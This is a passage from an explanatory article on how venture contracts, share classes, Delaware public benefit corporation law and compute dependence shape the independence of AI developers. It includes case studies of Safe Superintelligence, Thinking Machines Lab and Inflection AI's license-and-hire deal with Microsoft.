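# Can an AI developer stay independent after taking venture capital from investors tied to big tech firms?

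## How investors gain a say in a startup and the clauses that limit it

Companies that train advanced AI models usually spend more than they earn for years, and investors cover the difference. Much of the spending goes to compute, the chips and data centers needed to train and run the models. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had used $126.8 billion of capital by mid-2026 and had produced no free cash flow overall. Anthropic's largest shareholders include Amazon and Google, which also sell it compute and build their own AI models.

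A developer is independent here if its own leaders or board can choose its research, products and safety rules against an investor's wishes. Whether they can do so depends on the developer's contracts more than on the size of the investor's stake. A shareholder with 15% may have no vote, while one with 5% may have the power to block a sale, and a supplier with no shares may be able to stop a training run by withholding chips.

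In the United States, most of those contracts start from templates published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture funds. Gesmer Updegrove's *NVCA Forms*, a law firm's guide, describes six core documents that most rounds with a fixed share price start from. The templates have many blanks and optional bracketed passages, so they show what the two sides bargain over but not what any one company signed.

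### What an investor receives in a venture round

In a venture round, a startup creates new shares and sells them to investors. Founders and staff hold common stock, while investors usually buy preferred stock, which carries extra rights. If someone buys the company, for instance, preferred holders can take back what they paid before common holders receive anything. NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, the 2023 text of its model charter, gives an example in which investors and common holders have 100 shares each, each preferred share is guaranteed $1, and a buyer pays $150. The investors receive $100 and the common holders $50. Founders and investors can therefore disagree about whether to accept a middling offer.

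The price of a share depends on the valuation that the startup and the investor agree on. For example, a startup might have 10 million shares, of which founders hold 6 million, staff 2 million and early investors 2 million. A large technology company offers to invest $2 billion at a "pre-money" valuation of $8 billion, which is the startup's value before the new cash arrives. Each share then costs $8 billion ÷ 10 million = $800, so the new investor receives 2.5 million preferred shares. The company now has 12.5 million shares and a "post-money" value of $10 billion. The founders have sold no shares, but their stake has fallen from 60% to 6 ÷ 12.5 = 48%, an effect called dilution. Their stake is still worth $4.8 billion, but they no longer have a majority.

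They also lose the majority of votes, because preferred stock normally votes "as converted", according to the law firm Nixon Peabody. Each preferred share carries the votes of the common shares its holder could swap it for, initially one.

Stockholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive and approve large decisions. Under the model charter, preferred holders elect some directors as a separate class, common holders elect others, and both groups together elect the rest. NVCA's *Voting Agreement*, from the October 2025 set of templates, binds the stockholders to vote for particular people: someone chosen by a named investor, a founder, whoever is chief executive at the time, and perhaps an outsider acceptable to all the other directors. In the example, the founders can still fill the common seats because they own three quarters of the common stock. For the seats that everyone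 elects together, they have only 48% of the vote and need support from other stockholders.

An investor without a director on the board may ask for an observer, who attends board meetings and reads the papers but cannot vote. NVCA's standard *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) lets the observer attend all meetings and receive the same notices and minutes as the directors. The company may exclude the observer from discussions that would reveal trade secrets, harm it competitively or involve a conflict of interest. Large investors also receive financial statements and the annual budget, and may inspect the books and question the officers, again with an exception for trade secrets.

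Protective provisions probably matter more than any of this. They are lists of acts for which the company needs the preferred holders' consent, whatever the board or the other stockholders want. In the model charter the list includes:

- selling, merging or liquidating the company;
- changing the charter or bylaws;
- issuing new shares;
- borrowing above a set amount;
- changing the number of directors.

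The usual threshold is more than half of the preferred stock, according to Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet*, though a lead investor sometimes insists that the majority include its own vote, which gives it a veto. In the example, the new investor may not need that condition. If the early investors' 2 million shares are also preferred, the new investor holds 2.5 million of the class's 4.5 million shares, or 56%. It can then give or refuse consent alone, and the early investors lose their say.

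An investor-appointed director owes duties to the company and all its stockholders. An investor voting its own shares on a protective provision generally does not, and NVCA notes that it may follow its own economic interest. This makes a veto over new shares stronger than a board seat. The model list of protective provisions does not include research plans, product launches or safety rules, though investors can negotiate a longer list. Even so, a veto over fundraising gives investors significant power over a company that must raise money every year or so.

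Two further rights govern who owns shares later. A right of first refusal lets the company, and then the investors, buy shares a founder wants to sell, on the terms an outsider has offered. A right of first offer lets large investors buy enough new shares in each round to keep their percentage. The early investors in the example own 20% before the deal, so they could buy 500,000 of the 2.5 million new shares for $400 million. They would then hold 2.5 million preferred shares to the newcomer's 2 million, giving them, instead of the newcomer, 56% of the preferred. In practice investors often waive the right and negotiate their allocations, as NVCA acknowledges, but having it strengthens their bargaining position.

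Some investors start by lending through a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares later, often at the next funding round. Until then, the note normally carries no vote. Founders short of time like notes because they can put off negotiating a valuation, but this also delays the dilution, which can be severe. The model charter has an optional clause requiring the preferred shareholders' consent before the company may "obligate itself to issue" shares, and this clause also covers convertible notes.

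### Three kinds of tie to a large technology company

The templates treat investors differently according to what else they do, and the difference matters a good deal for AI developers.

The tie is closest when the technology company itself invests. Such a strategic investor also supplies the startup, buys from it or competes with it, and may care more about those dealings than about the return on its shares. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest equity investors and also its largest "revenue counterparties", in PitchBook's phrase, so if either reduced its support, Anthropic would lose both sales and access to capital. The NVCA advises caution with strategic investors "that may in fact compete" and suggests considering extra limits on any board observer they appoint.

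A company can also invest through a venture arm, a subsidiary or fund that manages the parent's money, such as Alphabet's GV or Nvidia's NVentures. The arm may have its own staff and may seek only a profit. But the model agreement lets an investor share confidential information with its affiliates, including its parent, in the ordinary course of business, provided it tells them to keep the information secret. The recipient may use the information only to monitor the investment. A startup has little means of checking whether the recipient obeys that limit. A founder who worries about the parent would do better to have the contract bar the arm from sharing any confidential information with it.

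The loosest tie between a startup and a large technology company or rival developer is an independent venture fund that owns part of both. Under the templates, a fund does not count as a "Competitor" if it and its affiliates hold less than 20% of any rival and cannot appoint a director there, and most large funds expect to be exempted by name. In a separate clause, the company agrees that a fund may back other firms "whether or not such enterprise has products or services that compete". The fund still has duties of confidentiality, and any director it appoints still has a director's duties. Such a fund does not sell cloud computing or develop its own models. It puts pressure on the startup because it must return other people's money with a profit within a set number of years.

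### Clauses that limit votes and board power

The most direct protection is to sell the investor non-voting stock. If the 2.5 million new shares in the example carry no vote, the founders have 6 million of 10 million votes and keep their 60% of the vote. Anthropic did this with its strategic investors. Its Class N shares have "no voting rights, except as otherwise required by law", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public. Amazon and Google would together hold more than 28% of the stock after the offering, generally without votes, based on the stakes reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

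Non-voting shares still carry any votes that the law requires, and Delaware law by default gives each class of stock a separate vote on certain charter changes. Non-voting shares can also convert into voting shares. Class N shares generally convert when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer gains votes that Amazon could not use.

Supervoting stock instead multiplies the founders' votes. With ten votes per founder share, the founders in the example have 60 million of 66.5 million votes, about 90%. The general vote divides as follows under each arrangement.

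| Arrangement | Founders | Staff | Early investors | New investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 60% | 20% | 20% | – |
| New shares with one vote each | 48% | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| New shares without votes | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Ten votes per founder share | 90% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

Supervoting common stock does not count in the vote of the preferred class, so founders with 90% of the general vote still need the new investor's consent to issue shares or sell the company. Even stock without a general vote may keep its consent right, unless the charter removes it. Raising the consent threshold to two thirds of the preferred stock would give the early investors, who hold 44% of it, a second veto. To avoid the problem, founders have to shorten the list of matters that require consent or exclude the strategic investor's shares from the count.

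An ownership cap bars an investor from owning more than a stated percentage of the company. It prevents a gradual takeover through successive funding rounds, and it should override any right of first offer, which would otherwise let the investor keep buying. If the cap covers only issued shares, an investor can stay below it while holding convertible notes that would convert into a far larger stake. A cap also does not limit influence from sources other than shares.

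The simplest clause limiting an investor's influence on the board bars it from appointing a director or an observer. The investor then cannot vote at board meetings or hear the board discuss plans that go against its interests. It keeps its contractual right to see accounts and budgets and to meet with officers, unless the company negotiates that away too. If the investor also supplies the developer's computing power, it can infer a fair amount about the next model from the developer's orders.

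Founders may also secure board seats for themselves, but whether they keep them can depend on small differences in wording. In one version of the model *Voting Agreement*, a named founder keeps the seat only while he or she "remains a full-time employee". NVCA notes in a footnote that a board majority may control the founder's employment, so the other directors can remove the founder from the board by firing him or her. The chief executive's seat passes automatically to the successor. A founder who leaves the company can also lose voting rights, because the template lets only people who still work there choose the founders' director. Where the contract gives common holders a vote on whether investors may force everyone to join in a sale, only those same people cast it.

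A stronger version gives one director extra votes. Mira Murati, who co-founded the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, has a weighted board vote. This arrangement protects against that director being outvoted by the others, but it makes the company rely on one person's judgment and helps its mission only if that person continues to care about it.

A third option is to let people with no financial interest in the company elect its directors. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, so investors cannot replace the board when they dislike a decision. Investors can still decline to fund the company, and the strength of the arrangement depends on the rules for who picks the trustees and who can amend the charter.

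Timing affects all these clauses. Charter changes are also a protected matter, and some versions cover any change while others cover only those that harm the preferred stock. A startup needs nobody's permission to adopt supervoting shares or a trust before its first large round, but afterward it may need permission from the investor whose power it wants to limit.

The six standard documents deal with shares, so a promise that the developer can use rival clouds belongs in its commercial contract with its compute provider. If that contract isn't exclusive, the developer can move work elsewhere when a provider that is also an investor raises prices or makes demands. This freedom may be less useful than it looks, because a developer with a large cloud commitment (a promise to spend a given sum with one provider) must pay whether or not it also buys elsewhere, and moving a training system between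 different kinds of chip takes engineers months.

### What Delaware law asks of a public benefit corporation

The remaining clause concerns the company's purpose. Most venture-backed companies incorporate in Delaware. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC* (2026) summarizes the rule there that directors of a conventional corporation may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits the stockholders financially. A director who turned down revenue purely to make the world safer would have a weak legal defense.

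Since 2013, a Delaware company has been able to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit business whose charter must name a specific public benefit. Anthropic states its benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The *Public Benefit Corporations* part of the Delaware Code requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit when managing the company.

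The statute does not assign weights to the three, and it protects directors generously. Directors satisfy their duties in a balancing decision if they were informed, had no personal stake, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Delaware also lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. If a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the charter says otherwise.

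Only stockholders can sue a PBC's board over the balance. The directors owe no duty to the public on account of its interest in the stated benefit, so neither a person injured by an unsafe model nor a charity that shares the mission can sue to enforce it. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, which in the example means 250,000 shares worth $200 million. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, they need only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $800 a share, $2 million is 2,500 shares. Many of the investors who can sue bought their shares for the financial return.

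For thirteen years no Delaware court ruled on these duties. The first decision came on July 29, 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*), and concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students. MPower's debt agreements required it to have $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and its attempts to sell shares had failed (Barnes & Thornburg, *Delaware Court of Chancery Addresses Whether Revlon Applies to PBCs*). A committee of independent directors negotiated a rescue with two existing investors, one of which had two designees on the board. The investors received convertible debt that would raise their stake in the company from about 25% to nearly 85%.

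Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not properly tested the market for a better deal. In a conventional corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, a rule known as *Revlon* after the 1986 case that established it. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors must instead balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests, even in a sale of control. He applied the statutory protection and dismissed the claims.

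The board of an AI developer organized as a PBC could cite the ruling with some confidence if it rejected a technology company's high bid because the buyer would drop the developer's safety rules. But the ruling could also protect a board that gives investors control, as the winning board in this case had done. The plaintiffs complained about money and did not argue that the committee had neglected the public benefit, so a court has yet to decide how much attention a board must pay to the mission.

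Leaving PBC status has also become easier. In 2020, Delaware abolished the supermajority vote for converting to or from PBC status, along with the right of dissenting stockholders to have a court set a cash price for their shares. The board must still propose the change, but if it did, the founders in the example could not block it with their 48%. PBC status therefore protects directors who want to put the mission first but does little to constrain those who don't, and whoever elects the board decides which kind of director the company has.

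### What AI founders have recently obtained

Founders' bargaining power varies with the market, and for a few AI companies it has been exceptionally high. *When Everyone Wants In*, a May 2026 survey of deal terms by the law firm Goodwin, attributes this to investors competing for stakes in a small number of companies while holding a record amount of uninvested money ($4.63 trillion worldwide in mid-2025).

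In the most contested rounds, founders now ask for several protections together, and earlier. They seek supervoting stock with ten votes per share, and a board majority or extra votes for their own directors that, unlike the standard founder's seat, they keep after leaving their jobs. Some obtain protective provisions of their own, which give their common stock a veto over mergers, later funding rounds, changes of direction, and the hiring or firing of executives. Others narrow the investors' veto rights, for instance by letting investors block a sale only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their investment. This limits the preferred class's veto, which supervoting stock does not affect.

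Goodwin bases its account on its own view of the market and doesn't count how many deals contain each term. It says these terms appear in a narrow slice of the market and that investor-friendly provisions remain the norm elsewhere. It adds that terms from prominent deals tend to reach ordinary ones over time, but that whether these will do so depends on how long the present market lasts. Better figures exist for companies that go public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all companies that went public that year, the share was 41%, compared with roughly 10% over the previous four and a half decades. These figures cover only companies that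 lasted long enough to list, so they are little help in studying founders who lost control before that point.

### Three routes by which control is lost

Founders can lose control through votes if investors collect enough shares, board seats or consent rights to overrule them or block their plans. Most of the clauses above address this risk, and a founder with good lawyers and eager investors can remove much of it.

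Investors can also gain control when a developer depends on them. An investor that supplies a developer's compute, or sells the developer's models to its own customers, can make demands without casting a vote, because the developer would suffer if the investor withdrew. Limiting the investor to non-voting stock does not prevent this. Having several suppliers and sales channels helps to the extent that the developer could do without any one of them.

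The need for growth is the hardest of the three to limit with a clause, because it exists even if no investor demands anything. A developer that spends more than it earns must persuade someone to fund it again, at a share price that rewards earlier investors. MPower's directors gave up control because the company needed $17 million by a fixed date and had failed to raise it by selling shares. The standard contracts also add a deadline. Under NVCA's template, holders of a majority of the investors' stock may require the company to register its shares for public sale, typically starting three to five years after the deal, if the offering would raise more than $20 million. The new investor in the example, with 56%, could make that demand alone. Well before then, the founders will know that delaying a model for a safety test also delays revenue, and the share price in the next round depends on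 that revenue.

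## Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab: founders who kept the votes

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, both left the company in 2024. Each founded an AI developer and raised billions of dollars before having anything to sell. Much of the money came from venture funds that also own parts of larger AI companies, and from Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. Investors competed hard for a stake, so both founders could ask for unusual terms. Murati reportedly obtained a vote that outweighs the rest of her board. The two companies are therefore a good test of whether voting control is enough to keep a developer independent.

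### Who paid for the two companies

Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. That September the company announced that it had raised its first $1 billion, at a valuation of $5 billion. The investors included the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's finances. SSI did not announce its next round. According to press reports in spring 2025, it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, from investors led by the fund Greenoaks and including Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet. In July 2026 SSI announced a large investment by Nvidia but not the amount, which Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* reported as $5 billion.

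PitchBook puts SSI's total funding before the Nvidia deal at $7 billion, 智东西 reports, but the two known rounds add up to only $3 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave the same total a month after the deal, so the number may already include some of Nvidia's money. If it doesn't, SSI has raised about $4 billion that it never disclosed.

Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 as a public benefit corporation, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Reveals Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*. In July she announced a first round of $2 billion, led by Andreessen Horowitz. The other investors included Nvidia, the rival chipmaker AMD, Cisco and ServiceNow, according to Malik's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's AI Startup Raises $2B Seed Funding Round*. Reported valuations of $10 billion and $12 billion can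 both be right, because Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gives $10 billion as the value before the new cash. That makes the company worth $12 billion after the investment, so the investors bought about a sixth of it.

Nvidia invested again in March 2026, and a third round was under negotiation in the autumn.

| Company | Date | Sum | Valuation | Lead investor | Strategic investors |
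|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | None named | None named |
| SSI | Spring 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks (reported) | Alphabet, Nvidia (reported) |
| SSI | July 2026 | $5 billion (reported) | Undisclosed | None named | Nvidia |
| Thinking Machines | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Andreessen Horowitz | Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, ServiceNow |
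| Thinking Machines | March 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None named | Nvidia |
| Thinking Machines | In talks, autumn 2026 | $5–6 billion | At least $40 billion before new money | Accel | Nvidia |

Andreessen Horowitz therefore owns part of both startups, which compete with each other for researchers and chips. It and Sequoia have also bought shares in OpenAI and in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Neither fund publishes the size of those holdings. A fund with stakes in several competitors can more easily absorb the failure of one of them. According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, four employees of Thinking Machines moved to OpenAI in one week of January 2026. Andreessen Horowitz had money in both companies, so a loss for one holding may have been a gain for another. There is no evidence that the firm encouraged the moves.

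### SSI's promise to work without commercial pressure

SSI's founders said they would build a single product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than people and does not endanger them. They promised that the company's business model would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) describes the plan as a direct route with no intermediate products. The company called this "scale in peace", which, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), meant developing capability and safety together and staying out of the contest for frequent updates and top benchmark scores.

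A company with no customers loses no sales when it delays a model for a safety test. It also has no product team pressing for a launch date and no quarterly revenue for investors to compare with a forecast. SSI has operated this way for two years. In July 2026, it had no revenue and did not plan to sell AI products soon. Its website offered little beyond a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs, and the company had published no research.

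SSI has also stayed small. LinkedIn showed 33 people associated with the company in July 2026, a crude count but probably the right order of magnitude. The $3 billion from its two known rounds comes to about $90 million per person. Even at AI researchers' salaries, wages alone would take many years to use up that money, so SSI's need for cash depends mainly on how much compute it uses.

As far as outsiders know, SSI's investors accepted all this without a date by which revenue must begin. *The Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by 智东西, attributed the 2025 valuation to SSI's reputation. If investors lose interest, a developer with revenue can fall back on its customers. SSI's business model frees it from customer pressure but makes it wholly dependent on the next funding round.

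How much formal power those investors have is unknown. SSI has named Sutskever as chief executive and Levy as president, but it has not disclosed who sits on the board, whether any shares carry extra votes, which decisions need investors' consent, or what rights Nvidia received. The prices suggest that the founders did not need special shares to keep a majority. If the reported valuations include the new money and there were no other rounds, investors bought 20% in 2024 and about 6% in 2025, which left the founders and staff with 0.80 × 0.94, or about 75%. At the 2025 valuation, Nvidia's $5 billion would have bought about another 14% and reduced that share to about 65%. An undisclosed $4 billion would change these figures, and investors may hold vetoes whatever their stake.

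### The vote that outweighs the board at Thinking Machines

More is known about Murati's terms, though only from reports of the negotiations in spring 2025, before the round closed. Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, describes a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. With four other directors, Murati would have five votes, and with six she would have seven, so investors could never outvote her by adding seats. Thinking Machines declined to comment on the terms.

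The founding team would also hold supervoting stock with 100 times the usual votes per share. A group with such shares needs only about 1% of the company's stock to win any general vote, because one share with 100 votes outweighs 99 shares with one vote each. With the more common ten votes per share, the group would need a little over 9%.

Murati's weighted board vote gives her little control if the stockholders can vote her off the board. The supervoting shares prevent this as long as the founding team votes with her, but a good part of that team has since gone to work for competitors. Startups can usually take back shares that a departing employee has not yet earned, but the employee keeps the rest. No one has reported whether the shares that former staff kept still carry 100 votes each. If they do, Murati's seat could depend partly on people who now work for Meta and OpenAI.

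Nnamdi Okike of the venture firm 645 Ventures objected that the arrangement "invalidates the core function of the board", which is to check major corporate decisions. If one founder wins every vote, the other directors have no real say in decisions such as when to sell the company. Okike expected few investors to agree to such terms. Murati still owes a director's duties to the company, but if she makes a serious mistake in good faith, the other directors can only advise her, ask questions and try to persuade her.

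The published case for the terms comes from other investors Garfinkle interviewed, not from Murati. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures pointed out that investors gain board seats with each funding round until they outnumber the founders and independent directors. The weighted vote prevents them from gaining control this way from the start. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings added that such terms sometimes only formalize the control a founder already has. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures said an investor might accept them because the investor risks little for a chance to own part of the next Google. He reasoned that a large company would probably pay at least the sum invested to get Murati's team, and that preferred shareholders would be paid first.

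Sands's argument is the best of these for a developer that cares about safety, because an investor majority could otherwise overrule a cautious founder, but it depends on the founder being the cautious one. Murati argued in June 2026 that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). A board that can outvote the chief executive is one such check, and under the reported terms her company lacks it. Thinking Machines' status as a public benefit corporation does not replace that check, because the statute leaves the directors to balance profit and mission, and Murati can outvote the other directors.

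The vote may also not be permanent. Garfinkle expects later investors to ask for conventional terms if the company's results are mediocre, and Murati can refuse only if somebody else will fund the company.

### Takeover offers and departures

Meta, which was building its own AI lab, tried to buy both companies in 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approached Murati, but the talks did not get far, according to Sources' *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*. The Next Web (2026) puts the offer at roughly $1 billion, a figure neither side has confirmed. Press reports in June 2025 described an approach to SSI, which Sutskever turned down.

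These refusals are weak evidence that founder control matters. If the $1 billion figure is right, Meta offered a tenth of what investors thought Thinking Machines was worth that summer, and a board of investors would probably have refused too. Murati's vote would matter if a buyer made an offer that her investors wanted to accept and she did not, but there is no public record of such an offer.

Meta also tried to hire people from the companies it could not buy. It recruited Gross from SSI in June 2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. Palazzolo reports in *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati* that Meta offered large packages to several Thinking Machines researchers over the summer and that all of them declined. But in October, Andrew Tulloch, one of the company's six co-founders, left for Meta.

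Thinking Machines lost two more co-founders in January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz, a founding researcher. Murati told her staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, told her staff that OpenAI did not share Murati's concern and that the hirings had been in preparation for weeks. At least two more researchers left Thinking Machines the next day.

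Counts of how many people Thinking Machines lost differ. By April, The Next Web had traced nine members of the founding group to competitors: five to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI. It concluded that the company had lost most of the team it was built around. *Business Insider*, whose figures The American Bazaar repeats, counted about 13 departures from the founding team, or around a third. Its other numbers support the lower proportion, because the staff had more than quadrupled to over 150. The company therefore began with fewer than 40 people, and 13 would be roughly a third of them. Thinking Machines has since hired several times as many people as it lost, but those who left include three of its six co-founders, who are harder to replace.

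Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, attribute the departures largely to money. Some founding members received offers worth more than $100 million over several years. Ten such packages, if paid in cash, would cost half of the $2 billion Thinking Machines raised in its first round. A startup can offer its own stock instead, but researchers could sell Google or Meta shares within months, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing going public. Larger companies also had more compute for experiments. Some staff were frustrated that the company had no clear product plan, although a former OpenAI researcher in touch with them said it had since dealt with this.

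No voting arrangement could have kept these people, because California, where both startups have offices, generally does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. The departures also weaken Butler's reason for accepting Murati's terms. He assumed that a buyer would pay for the company, but Meta and OpenAI hired people one at a time and owed the shareholders nothing. In a license-and-hire deal, described in the next section, the larger company at least pays the startup.

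The January departures came while Murati was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion, and The Decoder cites reports that investors had grown uneasy. The former OpenAI researcher speculated that Simo had seen a chance to damage the fundraising, but Sources reports that the company had already been struggling for a couple of months to find investors. Murati's vote probably mattered most to her at this point. A board controlled by investors, faced with a stalled round and the loss of half the co-founders, might well have looked for a new chief executive or a buyer. Murati's investors are not reported to have wanted either, but under the reported terms they could not have forced either through the board.

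### Nvidia as shareholder and supplier

Two months later, Thinking Machines got much of what it needed from Nvidia. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a "significant investment" by the chipmaker and a plan to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin systems from early 2027. A gigawatt is about as much power as 750,000 homes use, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). The two companies also agreed to jointly design training systems for Nvidia's chips.

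Thinking Machines is to buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware under the deal, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026) reports. The company had announced only $2 billion in earlier funding and had one product on sale, so it will have to raise much more to pay for the hardware. Some of Nvidia's investment will presumably return to Nvidia as payment for chips.

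In early September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was negotiating its next round. The article first gave the sum as at least $1 billion, which many outlets repeated, but the corrected figure is $5 billion to $6 billion, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, adds that the venture fund Accel would lead the round but Nvidia would supply about half the money. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz's briefing to its own investors. Two months later, Стаценко (2026) reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that the company was still preparing the round.

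If the round raises $5 billion at a $40 billion pre-money valuation, Nvidia's $2.5 billion will buy just under 6% of the company (2.5 ÷ 45), on top of what it already owns. That stake would carry almost no voting power against supervoting shares with 100 votes each. But Nvidia would also provide half of the cash and at least a gigawatt of compute. If it sent its scarce chips elsewhere, Murati would have no way to train her next model on schedule, even though she could outvote every director. She could buy from AMD, which is also a shareholder, but her engineers are designing their systems around Nvidia's architecture.

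A $40 billion valuation is below the $50 billion Murati had sought, but more than three times that of the first round. Investors, or at least Nvidia, therefore seem to have still valued the company highly after the departures. Nvidia has a reason to pay that an ordinary fund lacks, because a developer it finances is also a customer.

SSI made a similar agreement in July. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects the money to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips, so it already depended on a supplier whose parent was reportedly a shareholder. Having two suppliers could strengthen SSI's position if it can still use either. It is not public whether the Nvidia agreement is exclusive, but 余 interprets it as moving SSI from Google's hardware to Nvidia's.

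Before investing, Nvidia also had close access to research that SSI keeps secret from almost everyone, according to its announcement. The two companies will use SSI's ideas in developing Nvidia's computing platforms. SSI chose to reveal at least some of its secrets, presumably because no investor would commit $5 billion to a company with no products or publications without inspecting its research.

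The tenfold increase also weakens part of the founding promise. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that adding data and compute no longer brought the large gains it once had, and that the field was returning to an age of research. A small team testing ideas can operate on $3 billion for a long time. By July 2026, Sutskever believed SSI had research worth scaling up. If its compute bill rises in proportion to its compute, the same sum will last about a tenth as long, and SSI will have to go back to investors sooner.

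### What the founders chose to release

In October 2025, Thinking Machines began selling Tinker, a service for adapting other developers' open models to particular tasks. In July 2026 it released Inkling, its first model trained from scratch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the model has 975 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 41 billion of them at a time. The company published the full weights, so anyone can download and modify the model.

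An investor interested only in quick revenue might have preferred to keep such a model private and charge for access. The release fits Murati's stated aim of building AI that people can "shape and make their own", and no investor is known to have opposed it. But it also suits Nvidia, because people who download an open model need chips to run it, and the March agreement included a commitment to broaden access to open models. Outsiders can't tell how free Murati is to go against Nvidia's wishes until the two disagree.

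SSI may be about to change its approach. Sutskever had said that it might release nothing until it had made a fundamental breakthrough in making powerful AI safer and easier to control. But in early August 2026, the fund manager Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Later in August, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had access to a model that would be the year's most important release. He did not name the developer, but 机器之心 and others inferred that it was SSI. The company appears not to have released a model by early December.

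If SSI does release one, it could mean that Sutskever has the breakthrough he was waiting for, or that he now thinks people should see powerful AI before it is finished. It could also mean that SSI has a much larger compute bill and needs something to show its next investors. In all three cases, Sutskever could have all the votes, and no investor would need to ask for a launch.

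## Inflection AI: an investor hires the staff

Unlike Thinking Machines, which lost researchers a few at a time, the startup Inflection AI lost almost all its staff at once. In March 2024, Microsoft, one of its investors, hired them and paid Inflection about $650 million. This was an early license-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires most of its key staff without buying the startup.

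The fullest account is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). It omits most of the sums and some of the names as confidential, but press reports give several of them.

### How Inflection came to the deal

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022 as a public benefit corporation. Suleyman, who had co-founded the research lab DeepMind, was chief executive and Simonyan was chief scientist. The company trained its own models and used them to run Pi, a free chatbot designed as a friendly companion. In June 2023, a month after Pi's release, Inflection raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. The investors were Microsoft, Nvidia, Hoffman, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive.

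Hoffman sat on the boards of both Inflection and Microsoft, and he was a partner at Greylock, a venture firm that owned part of Inflection. Microsoft also gave Inflection a line of credit and limited what it could spend the money on.

Pi did not attract enough users. It ranked tenth among 14 chatbots by visits from the UK in early 2024, well behind the ninth, and its share was not growing. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for new models with so few users. Inflection considered selling to businesses instead, but according to a witness the CMA does not name, Suleyman wanted something else. The witness said the company then decided the Microsoft deal was right. The deal would let the team keep working on consumer AI with Microsoft's money, while a smaller Inflection served businesses.

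The deal came together quickly. The letter of intent is dated March 1 and Microsoft's board papers March 12, and Suleyman told the staff on March 19.

### What Microsoft paid for and who received the money

Microsoft made job offers to Inflection's employees and signed four agreements with the company:

- a non-exclusive license to Inflection's technology, for a reported $620 million;
- a waiver, for a reported $30 million, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring;
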